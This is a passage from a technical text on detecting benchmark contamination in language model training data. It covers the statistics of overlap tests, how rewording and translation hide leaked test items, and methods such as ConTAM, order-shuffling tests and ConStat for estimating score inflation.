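Even with a false positive rate of 5%, most of a test's flags can be wrong if few items are contaminated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 20 are contaminated, and the test has a power of 0.8. It flags 0.8 × 20 = 16 contaminated items and 0.05 × 980 = 49 clean ones, so only 16 of the 65 flags, or 25%, are right. If 500 items were contaminated, the same test would flag 400 of them and 25 clean ones, and 94% of its flags would be right.

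Actual false positive rates vary widely. Anand measured them for the test in which a model must complete a problem, using seven models and 60 recent competition problems, which Anand treats as unseen. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 items above, still with an assumed power of 0.8.

| Share of the problem shown | What counts as a match | False positive rate | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
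|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Exact | 0% (could be up to 0.9%) | 0 (up to 9) | 100% (could be as low as 64%) |
| 60% | Close | 2.1% | 21 | 44% |
| 80% | Exact | 8.6% | 84 | 16% |
| 80% | Close | 13.1% | 128 | 11% |

A low share of correct flags is acceptable in a first screen, because reducing 1,000 items to 65 leaves few enough for someone to read. Reporting all 65 as contaminated would be a mistake, since that is more than three times the true number. Ettinger and colleagues use the first n-gram hits in their program as a screen of this kind, and expect most of them to be false because the n-grams are so common. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) reports manual checks on 36 items that only an approximate search had flagged, including at least one false positive.

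For 95% of the flags to be right at the same power, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A rank-based test would need more than 1,100 controls to produce p-values that small.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, increase power by estimating the share of items that were in the training data and multiplying every p-value by one minus that share. If only 2% of items leaked, this factor is 0.98 and makes little difference, but it helps more when many items leaked. In one of their experiments, the method raised power from 52% to 86%, with a limit that allowed half of the flags to be wrong.

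### Testing the benchmark as a whole

Together, the 65 flags are evidence that the benchmark is contaminated, even though most of them are wrong. A clean benchmark of 1,000 independent items would produce 50 flags on average, and 65 or more only about 2% of the time. If the error rates are known, the analyst can also estimate how many items leaked. Each contaminated item raises the expected number of flags by 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so an excess of 15 flags implies about 20 contaminated items, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 38. But as Benjamini and Yekutieli point out, rejecting the hypothesis that every item is clean does not identify which items are contaminated.

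Shared sources weaken this evidence too. If the items came in groups of five that always matched together, 13 groups would be flagged, compared with 10 expected by chance. A clean benchmark would have at least 13 flagged groups about 20% of the time.

The best test for a whole benchmark depends on how the evidence is spread. Bonferroni works well when a few items have extremely small p-values, as they would if someone had copied them word for word. Niu and colleagues note that it can miss weak evidence spread over many items. They instead compare the entire distribution of scores with that of the controls, using a statistic called the energy discrepancy:

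2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|

Here U and U′ are the scores of random benchmark items, V and V′ are the scores of random controls, and E is the average. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Shuffling the labels "benchmark" and "control" gives a p-value for the discrepancy. The energy test detects differences in either direction, so a one-sided comparison would suit text overlap better.

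Their experiments show that a test can reliably detect overlap in a collection even when few of the overlapping items can be identified. They tested collections of scientific papers, half of which had been in the training data of the language model Pythia-6.9B, using scores based on how well the model predicted each paper. The energy test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. Item-by-item testing, with a false discovery limit of 10%, identified fewer than 10% of the papers that had been in the training data. For medical records used to fine-tune another model, where the individual scores were much more informative, the energy test detected all collections and item-by-item testing identified about 75% of the records used in training.

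A long exact match in the corpus is much stronger evidence than these scores, so testing items one by one should work better when the analyst can search the training text. Short questions and edited copies give weaker evidence, which may only support a conclusion about the benchmark as a whole.

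## What overlap beyond chance can consist of

When a benchmark's overlap with a corpus is significant, the natural conclusion is that the benchmark leaked. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The benchmark overlaps with the corpus more than the null model predicts.
2. The null model covers every innocent source of overlap.
3. Therefore some test items, or versions of them, were in the training data.

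A small p-value is evidence that the overlap exceeds chance, but even a p-value of one in a billion doesn't show where the shared text came from. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 benchmarks leaked and the test flags them all. It also flags 180 clean benchmarks because they share a template or a source with the corpus that the null model leaves out. At the 5% level, it flags another 36 of the remaining 720 by chance. Only 100 of the 316 flagged benchmarks, or 32%, then leaked. A stricter level of 0.01% removes practically all of the 36 chance results but not the 180, so the share of correct flags rises only to 36%. To do much better, the analyst has to improve the null model or read the matches.

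### Which kinds of text match

Zhang and colleagues compared several test sets with the Pile and sorted examples of the shared strings by type.

| Type of overlap | Test set | Shared text | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | MATH, competition problems | A fraction made of the sums 2−4+6−8+10−12+14 and 3−6+9−12+15−18+21 | None likely |
| Quotation from a book | NarrativeQA, questions about stories | "M. Emanuel was away three years" | Both contain text from the novel *Villette* |
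| Quotation from the news | CivilComments, comments from news sites | A report on the removal of Baltimore's Confederate statues | Both contain the report |
| Stock phrase | LSAT, a law-school admission test | "could be a complete and accurate list of the" | Other exam questions use the phrase |
| Multi-token name | A data-cleaning test | "AF-S DX Nikkor 18-55mm f/3.5-5.6G VR Lens" | Any page about the lens contains its name |

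All of these strings would be extremely improbable if words were independent, so a test based on that null model would not distinguish between them. Control text in the same format would account for the stock phrase. It can also account for quotations and names, but only if it contains them about as often as the benchmark does. Few newly written documents quote novels as heavily as a benchmark built from novels.

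Zhang and colleagues picked these strings as illustrations and give no counts, so the share of each type is unknown. A string's type can also be ambiguous. They list this statement as a leaked MMLU question: if K is a normal subgroup of H, and H is a normal subgroup of G, then K is a normal subgroup of G. This false claim is standard in algebra courses, so a textbook could contain it without any connection to MMLU. Even an innocent match can be informative. Zhang and colleagues point out that the LSAT phrase suggests the corpus contains LSAT questions or similar ones.

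### A search for 24 benchmarks

*Infini-gram mini* gives a rough idea of how common the different cases are. The researchers took up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks, about 17,300 in all, and searched for each item's 50-character strings, one starting at every word. The strings came from the passage in reading-comprehension tests and from the question, without its answer, in question-and-answer tests. As before, an item is "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur in the corpus, and "suspicious" if 20% to 80% do.

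The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of the benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is filtered web text up to 2022, and the last two columns cover unfiltered web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
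| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Percentages calculated from the paper's detailed counts differ slightly from these, for example 34.1% for ARC-Challenge in DCLM-baseline and 7.6% for GSM8K in the first 2025 crawl.

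Chance cannot explain rates like 27.7% for MMLU, but the rates vary widely between crawls. In Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which extends the search to later crawls, the GSM8K rate is 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next one listed and 7.3% in the one after that. MGSM, whose problems come from GSM8K, goes from 0.8% to 72.8% to 6.0%. Most likely, a few pages with a copy of the test set entered one crawl and not the others. In the first 2025 crawl, the researchers traced most of the GSM8K matches to a single derived dataset. Hundreds of matching items can therefore come from a few pages, and a developer whose filters dropped those pages would have trained on almost none of the items.

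The researchers also sorted the dirty items by what the matching text contained.

| Content of the matching text | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (false positive) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

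The columns add up to between 97% and 98%, and the paper does not account for the rest. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, sorted each item using one snippet of about 850 characters around the item's rarest matching string. An answer key at the foot of a long quiz page would be outside the snippet, so some items in the third row may have had their answers on the same page.

Some of the items in the first row must be passages rather than leaked questions. In DCLM-baseline, 493 of the roughly 1,740 dirty items are passages from two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and CoQA, which leaves fewer than 1,250 from the other benchmarks. The first row covers 82.6% of the dirty items, or about 1,435, so at least 190 of the items in that row must be passages. A SQuAD answer is always a phrase from its passage, so every web page with the passage also contains the answer, even if nobody has ever posted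 the question.

The last row gives false positives as a share of the flagged items, not of the clean ones. For DCLM-baseline, 1% of the flagged items is about 17, or roughly 0.1% of the clean items. If the 493 passages also count as false positives, the false positive rate is about 3%, or 30 times as high. The rate thus depends more on how contamination is defined than on how accurate the search is.

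Both figures apply only to the 80% threshold. Another 1,145 items were suspicious in DCLM-baseline, but nobody sorted them. They include 341 of the 1,000 HellaSwag items, although HellaSwag has no dirty items. A rule that flags a question for a single shared string would include many such items, so its share of false positives could be far above 3%.

### Hard cases

Even after reading every match, an analyst has to decide what counts as a version of a test item. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, propose a narrower definition than the one used so far, under which contamination is leaked information that provides a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. The two definitions give different results in several common cases.

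One kind of overlap beyond chance is a shared Wikipedia passage, which the broader definition covers if the passage is part of the test item. Such passages are also common in other searches. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) checked about 155 million English web documents against a large set of benchmarks and found the most matches with BoolQ, which pairs yes-or-no questions with encyclopedia passages. Palavalli and colleagues generally treat training on a test's inputs without its labels as "transductive learning", which they do not count as contamination. This distinction is harder to apply to SQuAD, because the passage contains the answer but does not indicate which phrase answers which question. Whether or not this counts as contamination, the model also receives the passage during the test, so having seen it before reveals less than having seen a closed-book question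 and its answer would. Reporting matching passages separately from matching questions is most informative.

A shared template is harder to classify. *SoftMatcha 2* gives an example of what it calls "template leakage", in which a MATH problem is about two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by a solution. Under the narrower definition, this looks more like what Palavalli and colleagues call prior task understanding, since nothing in the corpus indicates that the answer to the test problem is 18. Algebra textbooks have used this form of problem for generations, so a newly written exercise could match the corpus just as closely. Such a match is therefore a poor sign of a leak, and a comparison with control text that has the same templates would classify it as innocent.

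Shared templates made up a substantial part of the additional matches that approximate search found in that study. An exact search had flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the approximate search flagged 36 more. The researchers judged that 18 of those 36 were reworded copies, some differing only by a comma, 11 were shared templates and seven were false positives.

A question copied without its answer is contamination under the broader definition and transductive learning under the narrower one. *Infini-gram mini* gives two examples. A blog post quoted a difficult GPQA question, with permission, to show readers what the test was like. The derived dataset behind most of the GSM8K matches pairs the questions with wrong solution steps and wrong final answers, to test whether models notice errors. The broader definition is better for a test of overlap, because comparing texts can establish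 that the question was there but not whether seeing it helped the model.

Very short questions are the clearest false positives. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, matched an unrelated dialogue in DCLM-baseline. The question has only 28 characters, so the search must have treated it as a single string, and one match made it 100% dirty. At 4.8 bits per token, a particular string of six tokens should occur by chance about 2,000 times in a trillion tokens. Preventing this error requires a minimum length or an expected count for each string, because no threshold on the share of matching strings can rule out a question whose only string matches.

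Multiple-choice options also cause false matches between longer questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows two MMLU questions about different theorems that list the same options in the same order: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, the questions share twelve consecutive words, which contain five 8-grams.

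### Contamination without shared wording

The opposite error is to miss contamination because the leaked version is worded differently. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by having a language model rewrite each test item, and rewrite it again if a detection method still recognised it. In their GSM8K example, about a woman who sells duck eggs, the original and the rewrite share at most four consecutive words. Their 8-gram containment is therefore zero. The probability of an overlap of zero or more is 1 under any null model, so a better null model cannot reveal the leak.

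Training on the rewritten items raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, when both the questions and the options were rewritten, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. These experiments used the whole test set, 16 times over for MMLU, so they show that the problem is possible but not how often it occurs. To estimate how often, Yang and colleagues searched real training data. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the most similar training texts for each test item, and then asked GPT-4 whether any was a rephrased version. They found 8% to 18% of HumanEval in parts of two training corpora, and 12.8% in a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. *Infini-gram mini* later found no dirty HumanEval items in the Pile or DCLM-baseline. The corpora differ, but a gap this large would be expected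 if most copies had been reworded.

Translation hides a leak even more completely, because an English question and its Arabic translation share little beyond numerals. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test items and then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose with exposure in all four, for example from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. One common method of detecting training data from a model's word probabilities did no better than chance on MMLU. On XQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the effects were mixed, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure.

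The study has no condition in which the models trained on an equal amount of Arabic questions from outside the test, so part of the MMLU gains may come from more practice with the format. Gemma, for instance, started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and reached only 28.4%.

Translated training data is now available in very large amounts. Idahl and colleagues translated 155 million documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. Their check of the English originals flagged 34,969 documents, which is about 0.02% of the total, not the 0.0002% they print. The released corpus still contains these documents in up to 36 languages each, or up to 1.26 million translated versions. They consider the risk low, and training a small model on the English originals with and without the flagged documents made no consistent difference. But searching the translations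 for English test items would find almost none of them. Checking the originals before translation is better, but it requires access to them.

### Semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extend the idea beyond reworded items. They count any training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and all the data from its later training stages. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the most similar texts and had a language model judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems.

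They then ran the duplicates they had found through published methods for removing benchmark items. The table gives the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Estimated Jaccard coefficient of at least 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
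| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The figures are low partly because the Olmo team had already removed some of the copies that such methods can find. Even so, a test based on the Jaccard coefficient would miss almost all of what remained.

The figure for Codeforces is less certain than the one for MBPP. A problem counts as duplicated if even one candidate text is judged a duplicate, and each problem had up to 500 candidates, 100 from each of five datasets. If the judge's errors were independent, wrongly accepting 0.28% of the pairs would produce a rate of 75.9% even with no real duplicates. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, although a stronger model then reviewed the pairs it had accepted. Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge also missed real duplicates, but wrongly accepted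 pairs could make the Codeforces rate too high. When they looked only at the closest match, 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far too many to attribute to the judge's errors.

The broad definition again raises the question of innocent overlap. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the corpus is a function that does this. Programmers often write such functions without having seen MBPP, so a rate of 100% may mean only that the test consists of very common tasks. Newly written Python exercises of the same difficulty could serve as controls. If they also had duplicates in the corpus nearly every time, MBPP would show no excess. The same rank-based test could be used, with the number of semantic duplicates replacing the number of shared n-grams. Spiesberger and colleagues did not make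 this comparison, but they found that easier Codeforces problems have duplicates more often, as one would expect if most duplicates arose independently.

Duplicates that arise innocently can still affect a score. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on artificial semantic duplicates of half the items. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, while training on similar texts that were not duplicates left it at 65–69%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy. The MuSR result is a problem for any method that labels items one by one, because the items that improved had no duplicates in the added data.

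### What a non-significant result can show

A non-significant result is evidence against extensive word-for-word copying if the test had enough power to detect it. Suppose that in the earlier worked test with control text, only one of the 20 benchmark documents had high overlap, along with three of the 99 controls. The p-value would be 0.53. But the 95% interval for the benchmark's true rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%, so a substantial part of the benchmark could still have leaked. An analyst who wants to call a benchmark clean should report the upper end of this interval along with the p-value.

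With more items, the limit can be tight for exact copies and still be useless for reworded ones. Suppose a search finds no match for any of 500 independent questions. If the search catches 95% of exact copies, then at most about 0.6% of the questions were copied exactly, with 95% confidence. If it catches 6.1% of semantic duplicates, as the 13-gram rule did for Codeforces, up to 10% of the questions could have a semantic duplicate. If it catches 0.1%, as the rule did for MBPP, it would probably find nothing even if all 500 questions had one.

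A negative result is even weaker evidence after filtering. If a developer deletes every training document that shares a 13-gram with a benchmark, a later 13-gram search will find nothing, even if many paraphrases and translations remain. That search confirms that the filter worked, but it is not independent evidence that the benchmark is clean. To learn more, the developer would have to use a different kind of comparison, such as embeddings, and calibrate it on control items.

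A negative result also covers only the text that the analyst searched. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. Reinforcement learning is a late training stage in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for good answers. A search limited to the pretraining corpus would have missed even these exact copies.

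## Whether the model gained from the overlap

An exact copy of a test item in the corpus need not affect a model's score. The copy may have appeared once among trillions of tokens and left no trace in the model, or the model may have been able to answer the question anyway. Translated and reworded items can raise a score even though they share almost no wording with the benchmark. Overlap and advantage are therefore different hypotheses. The null for overlap is that an item shares no more text with the corpus than a comparable clean item would, while the null for advantage is that the model would do just as well on the item if it had never trained on that item.

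The second null refers to the same model trained without the leaked items, which usually does not exist. Researchers can train both versions at small scale. For a finished model, they need a substitute, such as its score on items that did not match the corpus or on a reworded version of the benchmark.

### Comparing flagged items with the rest

Singh and colleagues connect the two hypotheses with a method they call ConTAM, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. An overlap metric gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and a threshold divides the benchmark into flagged and clean items. The estimated performance gain is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean items. If a share f of the items is flagged, and accuracy is c on these and u on the clean ones, then

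gain = f·c + (1 − f)·u − u = f × (c − u)

If half the items are flagged, a gain of 10 points means the model scores 20 points higher on flagged items than on clean ones.

They applied four metrics to 13 benchmarks and seven models (four Llama 1 and three Pythia), for 91 model-benchmark pairs.

| Metric | What it measures | Pairs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | Share of the item's n-grams that occur in the corpus | 37 |
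| Token match | Share of its tokens inside any matching n-gram | 36 |
| Token extend | The same, but a match may continue past a few mismatched tokens | 33 |
| Longest match | Share of its tokens inside the single longest match | 54 |

The longest match did best on most benchmarks and was the only metric that showed a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP. The other three metrics add up all the matches in an item, so a mathematics problem can get a high score from several stock phrases in unrelated documents. The longest match did not do best on HellaSwag or on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Both evaluations take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that scattered fragments of the right answer may raise its probability, even if they come from unrelated documents.

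For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains were 25 points on Big Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For Pythia, they were roughly 2 to 8 points. Many matches had no measurable effect on scores, including on SIQA and COPA, two tests of common sense, where the metrics flagged up to about half the items.

Singh and colleagues also found that matching on n-grams longer than eight tokens misses items on which models do better. For the largest Llama 1 model on PIQA, 68% of items share an 8-gram with the corpus but only 34% share a 10-gram, and with the longer n-grams the estimated gain never exceeds about 4 points. But many of the extra 8-gram matches cannot be evidence of a leak, because even at 4.8 bits per token, a given 8-token string should occur about three times by chance in a trillion tokens. Models may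 still score higher on these items, because questions in common wording about common subjects tend to be easier. ConTAM counts a metric as having missed a case when the unflagged items include some with unusually high accuracy, whatever the reason.

### What the z-score tests

To choose a threshold, Singh and colleagues calculate

z = gain / (σ/√N)

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results over the whole benchmark. They then take the threshold with the largest z, separately for each model and benchmark. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy on the clean items differs from its accuracy on the benchmark only as much as that of a random sample of N items would. It takes the text matches as given, so it involves no assumption about how much overlap chance would produce. Rejecting it means that flagged and clean items differ in accuracy.

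The formula treats the clean items as an independent sample, but they are part of the benchmark they are compared with, so the two averages tend to move together. For a random split, the correct standard error is smaller by a factor of √f. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of them flagged, and σ is 0.5. Under the published formula, reaching a z of 2 takes a gain of 3.3 points, or a gap of 33 points between flagged and clean items. With the correct standard error, a gap of about 10.5 points is enough. For a threshold fixed in advance, the published z-score is conservative, especially when few items are flagged.

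Searching for the largest z has the opposite effect, because the largest z from many thresholds and metrics tends to be high even if none of them is related to the model's performance. An analyst could account for the search with a permutation test, which would shuffle the model's right and wrong answers among the items, repeat the whole search, and count how often the largest z is at least as high as the real one. This requires no new runs of the model. The search is unlikely to explain the average z of 12.1 for the longest match on Big Bench Hard, but it is a more serious concern for MBPP and Natural Questions, where the averages are 2.3 and 2.6.

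### Whether flagged items are simply easier

A difference in accuracy can arise without any leak. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 60% are hard, and a model that was not trained on any of them answers 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. The easy questions use more common wording, so the metric flags 70% of them and only 20% of the hard ones. Accuracy is then 71% on flagged questions, 56% on clean ones and 62% overall. The estimated gain is 6 points, and with 1,000 questions z is 3.0, although the true gain is zero.

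Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a search over unsuitable metrics could select those that flag easy items. The earlier reports they survey also suggest that difficulty matters. For GPT-3, the estimated gains range from about +7 points to −9.8. Having seen the answers is unlikely to lower a score by ten points, so in the negative cases the flagged items were probably harder than the clean ones, or there were too few clean items for a reliable estimate.

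One remedy is to test a second model that cannot have seen the same items. If that model also scores 15 points higher on the flagged questions, the 15-point gap in the example reflects difficulty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a similar correction. It estimates each item's difficulty from a panel of models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data, then compares items of equal difficulty. Few such models exist for old benchmarks, and they may be too weak to indicate which items are hard for a current model.

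### Training with and without the leaked items

Assigning items to the training data at random keeps difficulty from biasing the comparison, because the included items are then no easier on average than those left out. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data at random positions and held back 10,000 others. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (known as Chinchilla-optimal).

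| Model size (parameters) | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of a test item in the training data raise accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the largest. But the effect shrinks as training continues on other text. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, and had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues also inserted items four times into the training of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that increase disappeared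 after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of data, so a few copies seen early in training may have no effect on their scores. Copies seen late in training are a greater concern because little training remains in which to forget them. It is uncertain how completely models forget. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a model can forget even 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment, found that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five further Chinchilla amounts of data, and interprets the original results the same way. It also found a significant effect at the smallest number of copies but not at intermediate numbers, and suggests that the groups of questions may have differed systematically. If groups can differ in a planned experiment, the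 flagged and clean items of a real benchmark are likely to differ more.

Models seem to need more copies of a test set to gain on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set, and at around 100 they jumped to the maximum. On a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to become more probable than the others, whereas a memorised solution can fail at any token. If a model reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.99, it completes a 300-token solution only 5% of the time. Randomness in sampling also makes errors more likely, and at 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by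 a factor of 40.

The gains in that experiment vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the small models had memorised exact text. This finding does not hold for larger models. Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded test items, and it did much better on the originals. The small models may have been too weak to use a solution except by repeating it, since Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models could solve practically none of the problems.

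*The Contamination Paradox* reconciles the large and negligible effects by treating contamination as a dose. The effect depends on the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark, the model's capacity to memorise, and how much memorising the test set would reduce its training loss. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens. One copy is 0.02% of the training data of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but the share is about 2,000 times smaller in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to the gain unless one also knows the size of the corpus and the model.

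A model can also retain a trace of an item without answering it any better. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on data that included a single copy of the test set. Almost all of the models assigned its solutions a higher probability than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training would produce. The estimate extrapolates from five small model sizes, but the direction of the effect is clear. A test based on token probabilities might detect this exposure even if the score had not changed.

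### Shuffling the order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) looks for such a trace in the order of a benchmark's items. If the items are in random order and the model has never seen the file, the model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The simplest version of the test ranks the published order among random orders by probability and uses the same rank formula as the test with control text, so 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01. To reach smaller values, Oren and colleagues cut the benchmark into about 50 blocks and shuffle the items within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the original order, then use a t-test to check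 whether the mean difference is above zero. The t-test relies on a large-sample approximation, so its false positive rate is only approximately correct.

They tested it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on known numbers of copies.

| Test set | Copies in training data | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 0.462 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
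| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 50 | Below 10⁻³⁷ |

The test failed to detect any benchmark that appeared only once in the training data, and became reliable at about four copies. Its results on four public models were mostly non-significant. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easy version of the ARC science benchmark, which is borderline after correcting for the roughly 30 comparisons.

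The null requires no control text, universe or word frequencies, but the benchmark's order must be random. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files fail this condition, and they recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their items before publication. If the order is random, a significant result shows that the model has learned the order of the file, but not that its score rose. A non-significant result does not rule out that items entered the corpus one at a time, in another order or reworded.

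### Comparing the score with a second benchmark

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) test for the advantage directly in *ConStat*. They define contamination as performance on one benchmark that does not carry over to a similar one. Unlike the definition used so far, this one can count a model as contaminated even if it has not seen any test item, for instance because its developers chose among many versions by their benchmark scores.

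The second benchmark may be harder or easier than the first, so Dekoninck and colleagues use about 20 reference models to convert scores between the two. They match scores at the same percentile on each benchmark and fill the gaps with a smooth curve. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the first, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that the true inflation is no more than a chosen amount, usually zero. They compute the p-value with a bootstrap that resamples both the reference models and the test items, to account for the choice of models and the limited number of questions.

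What a significant result means depends on the second benchmark:

- If it is a reworded version of the first, the model has probably memorised wording.
- If it consists of new questions of the same kind, the model may have learned particular questions in a way that survives rewording.
- If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, the gap may have an innocent cause.

The GSM8K score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, appeared inflated by 36 points relative to MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is due to format, because a model can write out its reasoning on GSM8K but must choose an answer immediately on MathQA. When they used new questions of the same kind for comparison, they found smaller but significant inflation, such as 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 7 for Llama 3 70B on ARC.

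The researchers deliberately contaminated 61 models. The test detected contamination in 98% of them when the comparison used new questions, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. But the baseline curve comes from reference models, so if all of them have gained equally from the same leaked benchmark, the curve includes that gain and the test finds nothing.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also compares original and reworded items, and measures each model's gap against that of a clean baseline. The average excess was 0.187 for models fine-tuned on the test set and −0.012 for models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training split. Without the baseline, the method would have falsely reported widespread contamination on HellaSwag. The excess was −0.091 for models trained on the reworded test, because they had learned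 the version meant as the clean comparison.

### How much contamination a test can detect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how the power of such tests depends on the amount of contamination. Suppose a test gives each item a score, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. Let Δ be the difference between the average scores of seen and clean items, and σ the standard deviation among clean items. Their ratio, e = Δ/σ, measures how well the score separates the two groups. If a fraction α of m independent items were in the training data, the benchmark's average score shifts by αΔ. The standard error of that average is about σ/√m, so the shift in standard errors is

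αΔ / (σ/√m) = α × e × √m

A better score can increase e up to a limit ρ, which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and clean items. Let r be the probability of an outcome for a seen item divided by its probability for a clean one. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over clean items.

The same limit applies to every possible test. For one item from a partly contaminated benchmark, the likelihood ratio is 1 + α(r − 1). Over clean items, r − 1 averages zero, so the square of this ratio averages 1 + α²ρ². For m independent items the averages multiply, giving (1 + α²ρ²)^m. The further this is above 1, the easier it is to distinguish a contaminated benchmark from a clean one. At a false positive rate of τ, a standard inequality gives

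power ≤ τ + ½√[(1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1]

When αρ√m is small, the second term is about half of αρ√m. With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and m = 100 items, no test at the 5% level has power above 32%.

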